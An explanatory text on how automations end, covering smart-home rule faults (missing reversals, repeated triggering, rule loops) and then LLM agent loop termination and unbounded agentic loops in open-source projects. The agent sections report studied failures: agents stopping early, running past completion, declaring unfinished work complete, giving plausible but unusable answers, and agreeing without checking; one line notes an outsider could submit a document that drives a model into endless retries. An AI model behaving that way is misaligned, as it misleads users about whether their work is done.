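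Home Assistant can express both the start and the end of an action, but users have to write both themselves. *Thermostat is heating*, a page of Home Assistant's official documentation, gives an example rule that slows a ceiling fan to 30% when the bedroom thermostat starts heating. The rule improves heat distribution "only during active heating cycles", according to the page, but it has just a trigger, a condition and one action, and none of them restores the fan's speed when heating stops. The trigger fires only when the thermostat begins to produce heat, according to Home Assistant's *Thermostat started heating*, and the condition has no effect after that. If a user copies the example unchanged, the fan will stay slow until something else changes its speed.

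A Home Assistant user can write one rule that both starts and ends an action. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes a way to do this for a light bulb. The user labels one trigger "on" and another "off", and the rule inserts the label of whichever trigger fired into the command's name, producing "turn on" or "turn off". The study also found that some users could not work out how to make an action depend on which trigger had fired, although they commonly needed to.

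A user can ask Google Home to "turn on the lights next time I get home", and Google says it deletes such one-time automations once they start. Deleting the rule does not in itself turn off the lights. According to Linkdhome's *homekit automation guide*, Apple's HomeKit can undo an action after a set delay, though it cannot delay the start.

TapHome, a smaller home automation system, comes closest to what the heater's owner expected. It distinguishes a one-time action, after which the rule no longer controls the device, from a hold action, in which the rule controls the device for as long as the condition lasts. An event trigger always produces a one-time action, while a state trigger produces a hold action by default, with a few exceptions such as a toggle. The documentation gives the example of a light that one rule turns on and a second, lower-priority rule keeps off. The second rule can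 turn the light off immediately after a one-time "on", but after a hold "on" it can do so only once the hold ends. If the heater were set up the same way, with "someone is home" as the state, it would turn off at 18:40. Users can also set a minimum duration, which can keep a light on for at least five minutes after motion, or a maximum duration, which ends a rule's control even if its condition still holds.

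Some devices end an action themselves, as ordinary keypad locks do when they relock after someone opens them. *Helion* (2019) found that the major smart-lock brands did not consistently relock by default, and that the setup process on Samsung's SmartThings platform did not mention automatic relocking. The command "unlock" can therefore be an extended action on one door and a sustained action on another, and a user who replaces a lock may need a new rule without knowing it. Even a rule that includes a reversal can fail. In fewer than ten scenarios run on SmartThings, *Helion* found that the platform occasionally failed to carry out commands, including commands to lock a door.

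### The case against reversing by default

Some effects ought to last, so a platform that automatically reversed every sustained action when its trigger ended would eliminate missing reversals but create other problems. If a rule closes the water valve when a leak sensor gets wet, reopening the valve when the floor dries could start the flood again. Similarly, a door locked by a rule at night would unlock itself at dawn, which few people would want.

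Even when users want an effect to end, the obvious moment may be the wrong one. One of Mattioli and Paternò's participants wanted the stoves to go off only when they had been forgotten, not on every exit from the kitchen. A rule triggered by leaving the kitchen would turn off the stove whether the cook had gone to bed or just stepped out to answer the door. To separate the two cases, the rule would need another condition, such as the stove being on with nobody there for a certain period.

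A badly chosen ending can also cause an error. In the audit, one owner wrote a rule to turn off the porch light at 11 p.m. and came home late to a dark porch because they had forgotten to add "and I am home". Palekar and colleagues classify this as a missing trigger, which they think cannot be detected or prevented automatically. However, in *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes* (2016), Nandi and Ernst proposed working out the necessary triggers from a rule's actions. A platform that added an "off" to every "on" might therefore replace an error it can find with one that is harder to find.

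The right state to restore is not always clear, either. A heater would naturally be turned off, but the ceiling fan could be set to full speed, turned off, or returned to its speed before the heating started. *Home, SafeHome* (2020) describes a research system that cancels the effects of a household routine if the routine cannot finish. For some commands, it returns the device to its state before the routine began, for example by switching off a sprinkler. That works well within a few minutes, but over a whole evening someone may have adjusted the fan by hand, and restoring the earlier speed would discard that choice.

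An automatic "off" can override a later decision in the same way. Suppose a rule turns a lamp on at 18:00 and off at 23:00. A resident turns it off at 20:00, then turns it on again at 22:45 to read. At 23:00 the rule turns it off. The rule's "off" was meant to end the lighting it had started at 18:00, but the resident had already done that and later turned the lamp on for another reason. To detect this, the system would need to track whether the rule or the resident last switched the lamp.

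Some enthusiasts build such a record themselves. The Home Assistant rules that basnijholt published work with an add-on that adjusts lights automatically and marks any light someone has changed by hand. For most lights, but not those in the hall or on the stairs, a rule clears the mark after an hour if it is still there. If someone dims a lamp for a two-hour film, the automatic brightness can therefore return halfway through.

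## Rules that fire again or trigger each other

The heater rule fired once, at 18:00, and the heater ran for thirteen hours. Other rules cause problems by firing more than once. A single rule can repeat because its condition stays true, and two or more rules can keep triggering each other. A user who expected one action gets several, and in the worst cases the actions continue until somebody intervenes.

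### One pizza per check

Brackenbury and colleagues imagined a rule that orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. Zancanaro and colleagues explain that this rule can order many pizzas because the system uses cyclical evaluation. It checks the first rule, carries out its action if the conditions hold, and moves on to the next. After the last rule, it starts again with the first. In the fictitious smart home that Zancanaro and colleagues described to their participants, a full cycle took a few milliseconds, even with hundreds of rules.

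Suppose the system checks the pizza rule once a second and the user spends ten minutes within a mile of the shop. The condition is true at 600 checks, so the rule places 600 orders. If the system checked every five milliseconds, it would place 120,000. The user expected one order, placed when they came near the shop, but the system orders whenever a check finds that they are near it. Ordering a pizza doesn't move the user away from the shop, so the condition is still true after each order.

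This fault, called repeated triggering, occurs only when a state lasts longer than one cycle and the rule's action leaves that state unchanged. A rule that turns on the hall light if it is off avoids this problem, because its action ends the condition. The pizza rule could work the same way if its condition were "I am within a mile and have no pizza on order".

Some rules fire repeatedly without visible harm. If a rule turns on the heater whenever the owner is home, every command after the first changes nothing because the heater is already on. The owner may discover the repetition only when they switch the heater off by hand and it comes back on a second later. Repeated orders, payments and messages add up, so the same fault in a rule that spends money can empty a bank account.

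Rule editors often leave open how many times a rule will fire. Wang and Littman list this among the things the original IFTTT form could not express. Palekar and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in rules that join two states, where it is unclear whether the action should happen once or continuously.

### Three bookings, two or one

Suppose someone planning a single trip writes the rule "book when the fare is under $300". The system checks the fare every hour and finds $320, $290, $285, $310 and $280. A platform could interpret the rule in at least three ways:

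- **On the state:** book at every check that finds a fare under $300.
- **On each crossing:** book only if the fare is under $300 now and was $300 or more at the previous check.
- **One time:** book at the first fare under $300, then disable the rule.

| Hour | Fare | On the state | On each crossing | One time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | | | |
| 2 | $290 | Books | Books | Books |
| 3 | $285 | Books | | |
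| 4 | $310 | | | |
| 5 | $280 | Books | Books | |
| Total | | 3 bookings, $855 | 2 bookings, $570 | 1 booking, $290 |

The traveller wants one ticket, but that limit isn't in the rule. A travel agent given the same instruction would buy a ticket and consider the job done. Buying a ticket doesn't change whether the fare is under $300, so the software stops after the purchase only under the one-time rule.

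The same instruction can also produce different numbers of bookings on different platforms, depending on how often each one checks the fare. A system that checked every two hours would find only $320, $285 and $280. Firing on the state would produce two bookings, and firing on crossings would produce one, because the system would miss the rise to $310. If the system checked every half hour and each fare lasted a full hour, firing on the state would produce six bookings.

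Firing on crossings can also produce too few actions. If the traveller creates the rule in the second hour, when the fare is already $290, there is no crossing until the fifth hour. If the fare never goes back up to $300, the rule never books anything, even though the traveller can see a suitable fare. A one-time rule can fail too. If it turns off when it fires and the airline then declines the card, the traveller is left with no ticket and no active rule, so it should turn off only after a confirmed booking.

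*Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that Home Assistant fires a rule when one of its triggers becomes true and only then checks the conditions. In the paper's example, a rule turns on the office lights when a sensor detects motion and the sun is less than four degrees above the horizon. If the sensor goes on in daylight and stays on into dusk, the lights remain off, because the sun's height is a condition and not a trigger. To turn them on, the occupant has to sit still long enough for the sensor to reset, then move again.

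Users of such a system can be surprised that a rule does not repeat. The forum thread *WTH are event entities not triggered a second time* contains a complaint about rules that watch for a change in the kind of event a device last reported. Pressing the same button on a remote control twice produces two events of the same kind, so the recorded kind does not change and the second press does not trigger the rule. One contributor described a workaround, which was to remove two settings from the trigger and add a condition, but objected that users would need to know a good deal about the system to find it. Another had solved the same problem by moving the test from the trigger to the action.

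### Testing whether people foresee the repetition

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, the 2019 study that includes the pizza rule, examined how well people predict what faulty rules will do. Brackenbury and colleagues first described the temporal paradigms a platform could use to express rules, meaning the different ways a rule can deal with time. They then identified ten classes of bug, arising from control flow (which rules run and in what order), timing and inaccurate user expectations. The classes that concern stopping include repeated triggering and the infinite loop, in which one rule triggers another that triggers the first again.

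Each of the 153 participants worked within one temporal paradigm. Most of the bug classes made rules harder to predict, which supports the view that people's mental models are weakest where a rule's behaviour differs from its apparent purpose.

The finding compares buggy rules with sound ones, so it doesn't show what proportion of people would expect a single pizza. People at home could also be worse or better at noticing a faulty rule. Someone who has just been shown several faulty rules may read the next one with more suspicion than householders read their own. But householders know what their rule is for, and the arrival of a second pizza is a clear sign that something is wrong.

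Zancanaro and colleagues based the two faulty scenarios in their test on repeated triggering and the infinite loop. They reasoned that people can recognise either fault only if they understand that the system keeps checking its rules. They explained this to some participants in a tutorial.

Finding the cause of a fault is a different task from predicting it. Shaw (2024), in *Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules*, asked 16 people to debug four types of fault, including an infinite loop, with a dashboard that showed events in the order they happened and used arrows to connect causes to effects. Results differed significantly by type of fault, which suggests that success with one type is poor evidence of success with another. A version of the dashboard that could filter out irrelevant events received higher ratings, but people did not debug significantly better with it, though such a small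 study could have missed a modest benefit.

### Drawing the chain

A loop between rules is hard to spot because each rule can look harmless on its own. A triggering graph makes the loop visible. It shows every rule, with an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first rule's action can trigger the second. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein used such graphs in the 1990s to study database rules, which trigger-action rules take their form from.

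Consider two rules from Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*:

```
Rule 1: motion detected  →  unlock the door
Rule 2: door unlocked    →  send a text message

Graph:  Rule 1 → Rule 2
```

Motion sets off Rule 1, which sets off Rule 2, and the chain ends because no rule responds to the text message.

A graph has a cycle if following the arrows from a rule can lead back to that rule. If a home has *n* rules and their graph has no cycle, no chain of firings can be longer than *n*. A longer chain would include some rule twice, and the arrows between its two appearances would form a cycle. Each firing in such a graph can set off only a limited number of other rules, so all the activity that follows from one outside event must end.

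A chain of rules that eventually stops may still produce more activity than the user wanted. If Rule A triggers both B and C, and each of those triggers D, then D fires twice. If each of n rules triggers all the rules after it in the list, one event can cause up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ firings, which is 8 for four rules and 512 for ten. Wang and colleagues warn that an unexpected repeat could harm a patient if the action were injecting medicine.

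This guarantee applies only when a rule needs a new event each time it fires. The pizza rule has no arrow back to itself, since ordering a pizza doesn't bring the user near a shop. A check for cycles would therefore find no problem, but under cyclical evaluation the rule fires repeatedly for as long as the user stays nearby.

The graph also has to include connections that pass through the physical world. One rule might turn on a heater when the user comes home, and another might open a window when the room gets hot. The first rule can trigger the second by warming the room, even though no app sends a message between them. Someone who drew the graph from the apps alone would miss this connection and could conclude that a set of rules had no cycles when it did.

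### Why a cycle may still end

An arrow means that one rule can set off another, so a cycle shows only that a loop is possible. Wang and colleagues found a pair of IFTTT rules that shows the difference:

```
Rule 1: new calendar appointment  →  phone the user
Rule 2: missed call               →  add a calendar appointment

Graph:  Rule 1 → Rule 2 → Rule 1
```

If the user misses the first call, Rule 2 adds an appointment, which makes Rule 1 call again. The calendar fills with pointless appointments until the user answers, because only a missed call triggers Rule 2. Ignoring the calls therefore keeps the loop going, though most people would expect an unwanted caller to give up if ignored.

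A condition can also break a cycle. In another example from Wang and colleagues, turning on the bedroom light turns off the living-room light. A second rule turns on the bedroom light when the living-room light goes off and the home is in "away" mode. In any other mode, the second rule doesn't fire and the chain ends. In "away" mode it fires, but the bedroom light is already on. A platform that treats only real changes as events would stop there, while one that treats every command as an event would start another round. The graph is the same in every case, so it cannot be used to determine whether the rules will loop.

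Some cycles have no such way to end. If one rule turns a lamp off whenever it comes on, and another turns it on whenever it goes off, the lamp flashes until someone disables a rule or cuts the power. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could use a looping smart bulb as a strobe light, which could induce seizures.

### How often published rules form loops

Wang and colleagues' tool, iRuler, models what each action does to the devices and their surroundings. Starting from each combination of device states, it searches for a sequence of rule firings that produces a fault. It can therefore dismiss a cycle whose conditions can never be true at the same time, provided it has been given those conditions. But it searches only to a limited depth, so finding no fault is a weaker guarantee than having a graph without cycles. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis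 and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, which also simulates rules but lets the person who wrote them follow the simulation step by step.

To estimate how common faults are, Wang and colleagues collected 315,393 published rules from the IFTTT website in October 2018. IFTTT keeps private which rules each household has switched on, so they assembled plausible sets of 2 to 60 rules in several ways. One method favoured rules that many people had installed, and another took rules from a small number of services, assuming that most people use only a few. They ran 50 trials for each number of rules.

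Sets of more than 15 rules had at least one loop on average. Most loops involved two or three rules, and the longest involved nine, in a set of 30. A person might notice a two-rule loop by reading through their list, but would be unlikely to notice one with nine.

The study's best-known figure is that 66% of the rule sets built from popular rules had at least one fault. This figure covers several kinds of fault, most commonly duplicated actions, so it is not a rate of loops. Wang and colleagues also looked at the rules each author had published, assuming that the author used all of them at once. With duplicates excluded, about one in five authors with at least ten active rules would have had a fault. Some of these faults would have been conflicts or reversals, in which one action undoes another, rather than loops.

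These estimates could be too high, because IFTTT did not publish some details that might break a loop. For example, a rule about new appointments might apply only to those with a particular word in the title. The published data left out such settings, as well as the extra conditions that authors can attach to a rule.

The connections between rules were partly guesswork too. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from written descriptions whether an action could set off a trigger. The version that missed the fewest real connections still missed about 9% of them, which can leave real loops undetected. It also wrongly accepted about 22% of the false connections, which can lead to reports of loops that don't exist.

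There is therefore good evidence that ordinary published rules can combine into loops and that the risk grows with the number of rules, but the evidence on how many households have such a loop is much weaker. The growing risk matters to anyone adding to an existing set, because a new rule can complete a cycle among old rules that have worked well for years. The user naturally tests the new rule, sees it work, and has no reason to suspect the others.

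### Help from the forum, little from the tools

Anik and colleagues studied problems that people had run into, in the journal version of *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, the study that described how to start and end an action with labelled triggers. They collected 438 discussions about automations from Home Assistant's forum, dating from March to August 2022, and kept the 190 that included both the user's configuration file and a clear, accepted solution. Of these, 129 were about debugging a rule the user had already written, 52 were about how to build something, and 9 were about improving a rule that already worked.

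Anik and colleagues identified eight recurring remedies in the accepted answers, one of which was to replace the type of trigger. In the fare example, changing the trigger from a state to a crossing changes the number of bookings, even though the fare limit stays the same. Other remedies were as simple as correcting quotation marks or indentation.

Anik and colleagues then tested the 129 faulty configurations with six publicly available validators for YAML, the text format in which Home Assistant stores its rules. The tools detected at most 14 of the problems and fixed none. A validator can catch a misplaced space, but a rule that books three flights may be valid YAML. A user who gets no error therefore learns that the system can read the rule, but not how many times it will fire.

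The study does not establish how common repeated triggering or loops are among Home Assistant users. It covers only people who posted on the forum, who had noticed a fault and could share the configuration behind it. Someone whose heater receives the same command every second may notice nothing wrong. The study also excludes problems that nobody on the forum could solve, because it required an accepted solution.

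## How a language-model agent decides that it has finished

Users can calculate beforehand when a household rule will fire, but not when a language-model agent's run will end, because in the usual design the model determines the stopping point during the run.

### One run and its possible endings

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the receipts from March's email into a spreadsheet. The run might take four turns:

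1. The model requests a search for "receipt", and the harness returns 14 messages.
2. The model requests the text of all 14.
3. The model requests a spreadsheet with 14 rows, and the harness creates it.
4. The model replies that the spreadsheet is ready and requests nothing more.

The run ends there because the last reply contains no tool request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and OpenAI's *Running agents* both describe this as the normal way for a run to end.

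The run could also have ended in other ways:

| What ends the run | In this example | What the user has |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests no more tools | The fourth reply is only text | A spreadsheet and a closing message |
| A checker accepts the result | Another model agrees that the spreadsheet meets the user's condition | The same, with a second opinion behind it |
| The run reaches a bound | A limit of two turns stops it before step 3 | No spreadsheet |
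| An error occurs | The connection to the model fails after step 2 | No spreadsheet |
| The user intervenes | The user presses Stop during step 3 | Perhaps some of the rows |

Many errors do not end a run. If the mail program rejects the search, the harness can pass the error message to the model, which may try different search terms. Anthropic says that when the harness refuses permission for an action, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. But if the harness cannot reach the model, nothing can choose the next step. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of exception drawn from 55 earlier studies, including unavailable tools, failed calls to other services and text too long for the model to handle. It also lists "Stopping Too Early", although an agent that does this may produce no error message.

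An error can also end a run that was making no progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that kept clicking on the same page without learning anything new. The agent stopped because a content filter blocked one of the system's calls to its model and the run failed, not because the model recognised that it was stuck.

### Why the request does not settle the stopping point

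GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the harness in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop". The harness only checks whether the model's latest reply contains a tool request. It does not compare the agent's work with what the user asked for.

The run above would therefore have ended just as normally if the model had reported 14 receipts after the first search and never made a spreadsheet. It would also have ended if the model had written "Next I'll search for invoices" without requesting that search. The user might then wait for the search, although the agent had already stopped.

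Even when the model makes no such mistake, it has to judge how much work the user wants. Some shops write "invoice" or "order confirmation" instead of "receipt". A model that searches for those words too might find five more messages and finish on the seventh turn with 19 rows. Another might add a chart of spending by shop. All of these runs fit the request, because it describes a task but doesn't specify when the task is complete.

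A run can end normally even when the model has misjudged whether the task is done. Anthropic labels a run a "success" when the model finishes normally rather than hitting a limit or an error. GitHub sends one signal whenever the loop ends and another only if the model declares the task complete. A programmer who waits for the second signal learns more about what the model concluded, but the model can still be wrong.

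In the systems of cooperating agents that *MAESTRO* (2026) tested, about 75% of failures produced no error signal, only a plausible answer that turned out to be unusable. A user who watched only for error messages would have missed most of these failures. For example, someone who receives 14 tidy rows and a polite closing message has no sign that five receipts are missing. The 75% is a share of failed runs, so it does not show how often a normal ending hides a failure.

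### Adding a checker

Some harnesses let the user define "finished". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the command `/goal`, which the user runs with a condition to be met. Whenever the main model would return control to the user, a smaller model checks whether the condition holds. If it does not, the main model continues working. The goal ends when the smaller model judges the condition met or impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix.

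When a second language model checks the work, the main model no longer decides alone whether it is good enough, but the ending still depends on a model's judgement. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends conditions that require little judgement, such as the number of tests passed, along with a cap on the number of attempts. For example, it is easy to check that every row has a date and a total, but harder to check that all the receipts are there, because the checker would need some way of knowing about messages that the main model never found.

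GitHub's autopilot mode, meant for unattended work, has a simpler check. If the loop ends before the model has declared the task complete, the harness sends it an instruction to keep working, formatted as a user message. The harness checks only for the declaration, so a model can still end the run by declaring an unfinished task complete. The message tells the model not to do this while steps remain or errors need fixing, and to settle open questions itself. A user who is used to the agent stopping to ask when it is unsure in ordinary chat may therefore wrongly expect it to do the same in autopilot.

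Several agents working together do not automatically check each other either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer too soon, and ignored corrections among the causes of failure. If one agent reports 14 receipts and a second agrees without searching, the count is still based on one search.

### Termination miss and premature termination

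Bi and colleagues give formal definitions of two ways in which an agent can get the ending wrong. In a termination miss, the agent has already produced its final answer but continues to reason or use tools. In a premature termination, it stops before satisfying the required end conditions. In simplified notation:

```
termination miss:       a final answer exists at step f,
                        and the agent acts at some step after f

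premature termination:  not goalMet(last output, end requirements)
```

The function `goalMet` can be a yes-or-no question to a language model, which compares the last output with the requirements stated in the record of the run. The requirements include instructions about when to finish and any required parts of the answer, such as an explanation. The test is therefore only as good as the stated requirements. If the record shows a search with 14 results and a spreadsheet with 14 rows, the model may well answer yes.

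In a termination miss, an agent acts after its final answer, even though a reply without a tool request normally ends the loop. This can happen when the model gives the answer and requests a tool in the same reply. For example, it might write "Here is your spreadsheet" and also request a chart, so the harness makes the chart and the loop continues. A message from the harness, like the one in GitHub's autopilot mode, can also restart an agent that has already answered.

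If an agent makes the unwanted chart before announcing that everything is ready, it does not fit the formal definition, because nothing follows its final answer. It does fit Bi and colleagues' looser description of an agent that continues "beyond task completion". Most users would probably object to the chart in either case.

Neither definition depends on what the user expected, so these faults do not exactly match late and early stops. A user who wanted only a quick sample of the receipts might find that the agent stopped late, even though it stopped as soon as it had answered.

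To test software that diagnoses such faults, Bi and colleagues took records of successful runs and inserted faults that made them fail. The resulting 303 records cover ten types of fault in roughly equal numbers, including termination misses and premature terminations. Since the researchers chose the proportions, the collection cannot show how often agents make either mistake in ordinary use. It shows how hard the mistakes are to diagnose:

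| Method | Right type of fault | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole record at once | 18–21% | 2–4% |
| AgentScope, the researchers' own tool | 42–46% | 28–35% |

AgentScope turns the record into a structured graph of steps, then checks for each type of fault separately. The ranges reflect differences in the underlying model and in whether the software received the correct solution to the task. The scores cover all ten types together, so termination faults may be easier or harder to identify than the average. Even the better method, which had access to every step, named the wrong type in more than half the records. A user who has only the closing message is much less able to tell what went wrong.

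### Termination faults in 2025

An older study counted faults that agents had made on their own. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a classification of 14 types of failure called MAST. Three of the types concern stopping or repetition:

| Type of failure | Share of failure labels |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Being unaware of the conditions for stopping | 12.4% |
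| Stopping prematurely | 6.2% |

The shares of the 14 types add up to about 100%, so they show how the failures were divided among the types, not how many runs failed. Suppose two systems each produce 100 failure labels, the first in 1,000 runs and the second in 100. If 12 of each system's labels concern unawareness of the stopping conditions, the share is 12% for both, although the second system makes the mistake ten times as often per run.

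Unawareness of the stopping conditions was twice as common as premature stopping. Agents of the time may have erred more towards running on, but the difference may also be partly because unnecessary steps appear in the record and omitted work doesn't, which makes premature stopping harder for a judge to detect. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label failures at scale, after validating its judgements.

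These figures come from systems built on older models, such as the GPT-4 generation and Claude 3.7, and there appear to be no comparable published figures for 2026 models. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, or make them in different proportions.

### How long a run might last

A simple calculation shows why run lengths can surprise people even if an agent's behaviour never changes. Suppose that each turn has a probability of 0.1 of being the last. The average run then takes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 turns. The probability that a run is still going after *n* turns is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.9ⁿ:

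| Turns completed | Runs still going |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 28 | 5% |
| 40 | 1.5% |

Slightly more than half of the runs end within seven turns, and about one in twenty lasts 29 turns or more. A user who has watched a few short runs could easily mistake a 29-turn run for a malfunction, although the same process produces both.

A cap of 20 turns would cut off about 12% of the runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user loses when a run ends unfinished. Most runs would have ended before the cap anyway, so it lowers the average only from 10 turns to about 8.8. The right cap for one kind of task can be wrong for another. If harder tasks halve the probability of ending to 0.05 per turn, the same cap would cut off about 36% of runs.

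Under this model, a run that has reached turn 20 has another 10 turns to go on average, the same as it had at the start. The time already spent gives no reason to think the run is nearly finished, though the user may feel that it must be.

Real runs may not follow this pattern. The agent collecting receipts is unlikely to finish on its first turn, and much more likely to finish once the spreadsheet exists. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step may become less likely to finish. The probabilities also depend on the model, the task and the harness, so this table is not a reliable basis for choosing a real cap.

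### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls each of these stretches of work a "turn", but one stretch can contain many turns in the sense used here.

Most stretches were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the fall. The earlier rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so better models alone probably do not explain it.

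These figures do not fit a constant chance of stopping. If half of the remaining stretches ended every 45 seconds, about one in a thousand would remain after ten such periods, or seven and a half minutes. In Anthropic's data, it took about six times as long for the share to fall that low. A mixture of quick questions and ambitious projects would produce this pattern. Experience with many short tasks therefore prepares users poorly for the rare long one.

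Published estimates of what a model can do are no better as a guide to running time. Anthropic mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The agent may finish such a task much sooner than a person would, so someone who reads the estimate as the agent's running time might expect it to work for too long.

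Anthropic also compared how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster, and on such tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model sorted the reasons into groups, of which these were the most common:

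| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
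| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent's question is useful when the user is there to answer it, but otherwise it stops the work early. A user who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it asked for a password after two minutes and did nothing else. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

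Some users interrupted because they already had enough help, so the agent was probably late to stop. The 17% who found it slow, hanging or excessive are harder to classify, since an agent that hangs may have stopped making progress without ending its run.

New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted about 5% of stretches, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The difference may reflect how users supervised the agent rather than how much its behaviour surprised them. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users mostly kept that setting, so they could refuse an action before it began. They let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, and then had to step in while the agent was working if they disagreed with what it was doing.

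All of these measurements come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and they end in early 2026. They record when the agent stopped and when users intervened, but not when users had expected it to stop.

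## Agent loops with no effective limit

Even the rare long runs in Anthropic's data ended, but some agents contain a loop that nothing in the program is certain to end. Hou and colleagues call this fault an infinite agentic loop and define it as a path through an agent's program that can keep repeating costly actions, or keep adding to stored text, with no effective bound. The word "infinite" describes the code, since a real run would eventually use up the account's credit, produce more text than the model can take in, or attract someone's attention. For a user who expected an answer within a minute, any of these stops would come very late.

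### Why an exit is not a bound

Here are two ways to get a plan from a model:

```
A: ask for a plan until the reply is usable
B: ask for a plan until the reply is usable, but at most 5 times
```

Both programs exit when they receive a usable reply, but only B has a limit, because it stops after five attempts whatever the model writes. A keeps running until the model writes a usable reply, which may never happen. Whether a program stops can also depend on a tool's result, as when it repeats a search until it finds something.

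Hou and colleagues found a loop like A in LiteRAG, an open-source project. Its planner keeps prompting the model for a plan until the code can parse the reply, discarding the error after each failure. It also prompts the model again whenever it rejects a plan.

A loop with no effective limit can easily pass its developer's tests. Suppose a tool fails on one call in ten because the network is busy. An agent that retries until it succeeds will seldom need a third attempt, and the chance of five failures in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A developer who sees only network failures will therefore see the loop end every time. But if the tool fails because a record is damaged, every retry will fail for the same reason, and the agent will keep retrying.

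### A loop in bisheng, step by step

The main example in the study comes from bisheng, another open-source project. The loop is in the code that sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Simplified, it works like this:

```
finish reason = none
while finish reason is none or "tool calls":
    call the model with all the messages so far
    finish reason = the one given in the model's reply
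    for each tool request in the reply:
        if it is for a web search:
            add the reply to the messages
            add a tool message to the messages
        otherwise:
            leave this list of requests
return the reply
```

Suppose a user asks for the price of a train ticket.

1. There is no finish reason yet, so the code enters the loop and calls the model with the question.
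2. The model's reply requests a web search and gives "tool calls" as its finish reason.
3. The code adds two messages to the conversation: the reply, and a tool message, the kind that normally carries a tool's result.
4. The finish reason is still "tool calls", so the code calls the model again with the longer conversation.
5. If the new reply is an ordinary answer, its finish reason is different and the loop ends. If it requests another search, steps 3 and 4 happen again.

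The user expects one question to take roughly the usual amount of work. But the code keeps making calls as long as the model's replies lead to more, with no limit on searches, passes or time.

The instruction to leave the list of requests ends only the inner loop, though it looks as if it ends the outer one too. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the code adds nothing to the conversation. The finish reason is still "tool calls", so the code calls the model again with the same text.

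Each search also makes the next call more expensive, because the model rereads the whole conversation. Suppose the conversation starts at 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which providers charge, and each pass adds 500. Over *n* calls the model reads

2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

Ten calls use 42,500 tokens and a hundred calls use 2,675,000, so ten times as many calls use about 63 times as many tokens.

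When the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns neither text nor a tool request, the code adds an instruction to give a real output and calls the model again. Retrying is sensible after one empty reply, but the code doesn't limit the number of retries. Hou and colleagues also warn that an outsider without access to the code could exploit such loops by submitting a document or request that leads the model to keep retrying.

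### When a limit covers the wrong loop

An agent can have a limit and still run without end, because the limit may not apply to the loop that keeps repeating. Hou and colleagues check for this with bound coverage, which is whether a bound limits the path that repeats. In their example, an inner agent has a cap on its turns, but it sits inside an outer loop where an evaluator can send the work back.

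Suppose the inner agent writes a report and may take at most 10 turns per draft. The evaluator, another model, sends drafts back for revision until it accepts one.

| What the evaluator does | Drafts | Most turns the writing agent can take |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first draft | 1 | 10 |
| Rejects four drafts, then accepts | 5 | 50 |
| Rejects 99 drafts, then accepts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Never accepts | No limit | No limit |

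The cap works in every row. A developer who tests the writing agent alone will see it stop at turn 10, and may conclude that the whole system is limited. To limit the outer loop, the developer would have to cap the number of drafts, the total time, or the total cost.

A cap on the outer loop can also fail if an inner loop never returns. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves that an agent with a limit of *n* steps ends within *n* steps, assuming each model or tool call ends. The bisheng loop breaks that assumption. It runs inside what the rest of the program treats as a single model call, so an agent with a limit of 20 turns could stay in its first turn indefinitely.

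Where the assumption holds, a step limit also caps the cost. Liu calculates a maximum of $0.20 for 20 steps with calls at $0.01 each. The maximum rises to $0.40 if each step allows both a model call and a tool call, as in Liu's tests. In one of those tests, a research agent limited to 20 steps made 15 of a possible 40 calls. The calculation has to use the price of the most expensive call, which is usually the last one in a growing conversation.

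### Sixty-eight loops in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find out whether such loops occur in published software. It analyzes an agent's source code without running it, representing the code as a graph and looking for cycles, much as a triggering graph reveals loops among household rules. It then checks whether each cycle can repeat something costly and whether a limit applies to it.

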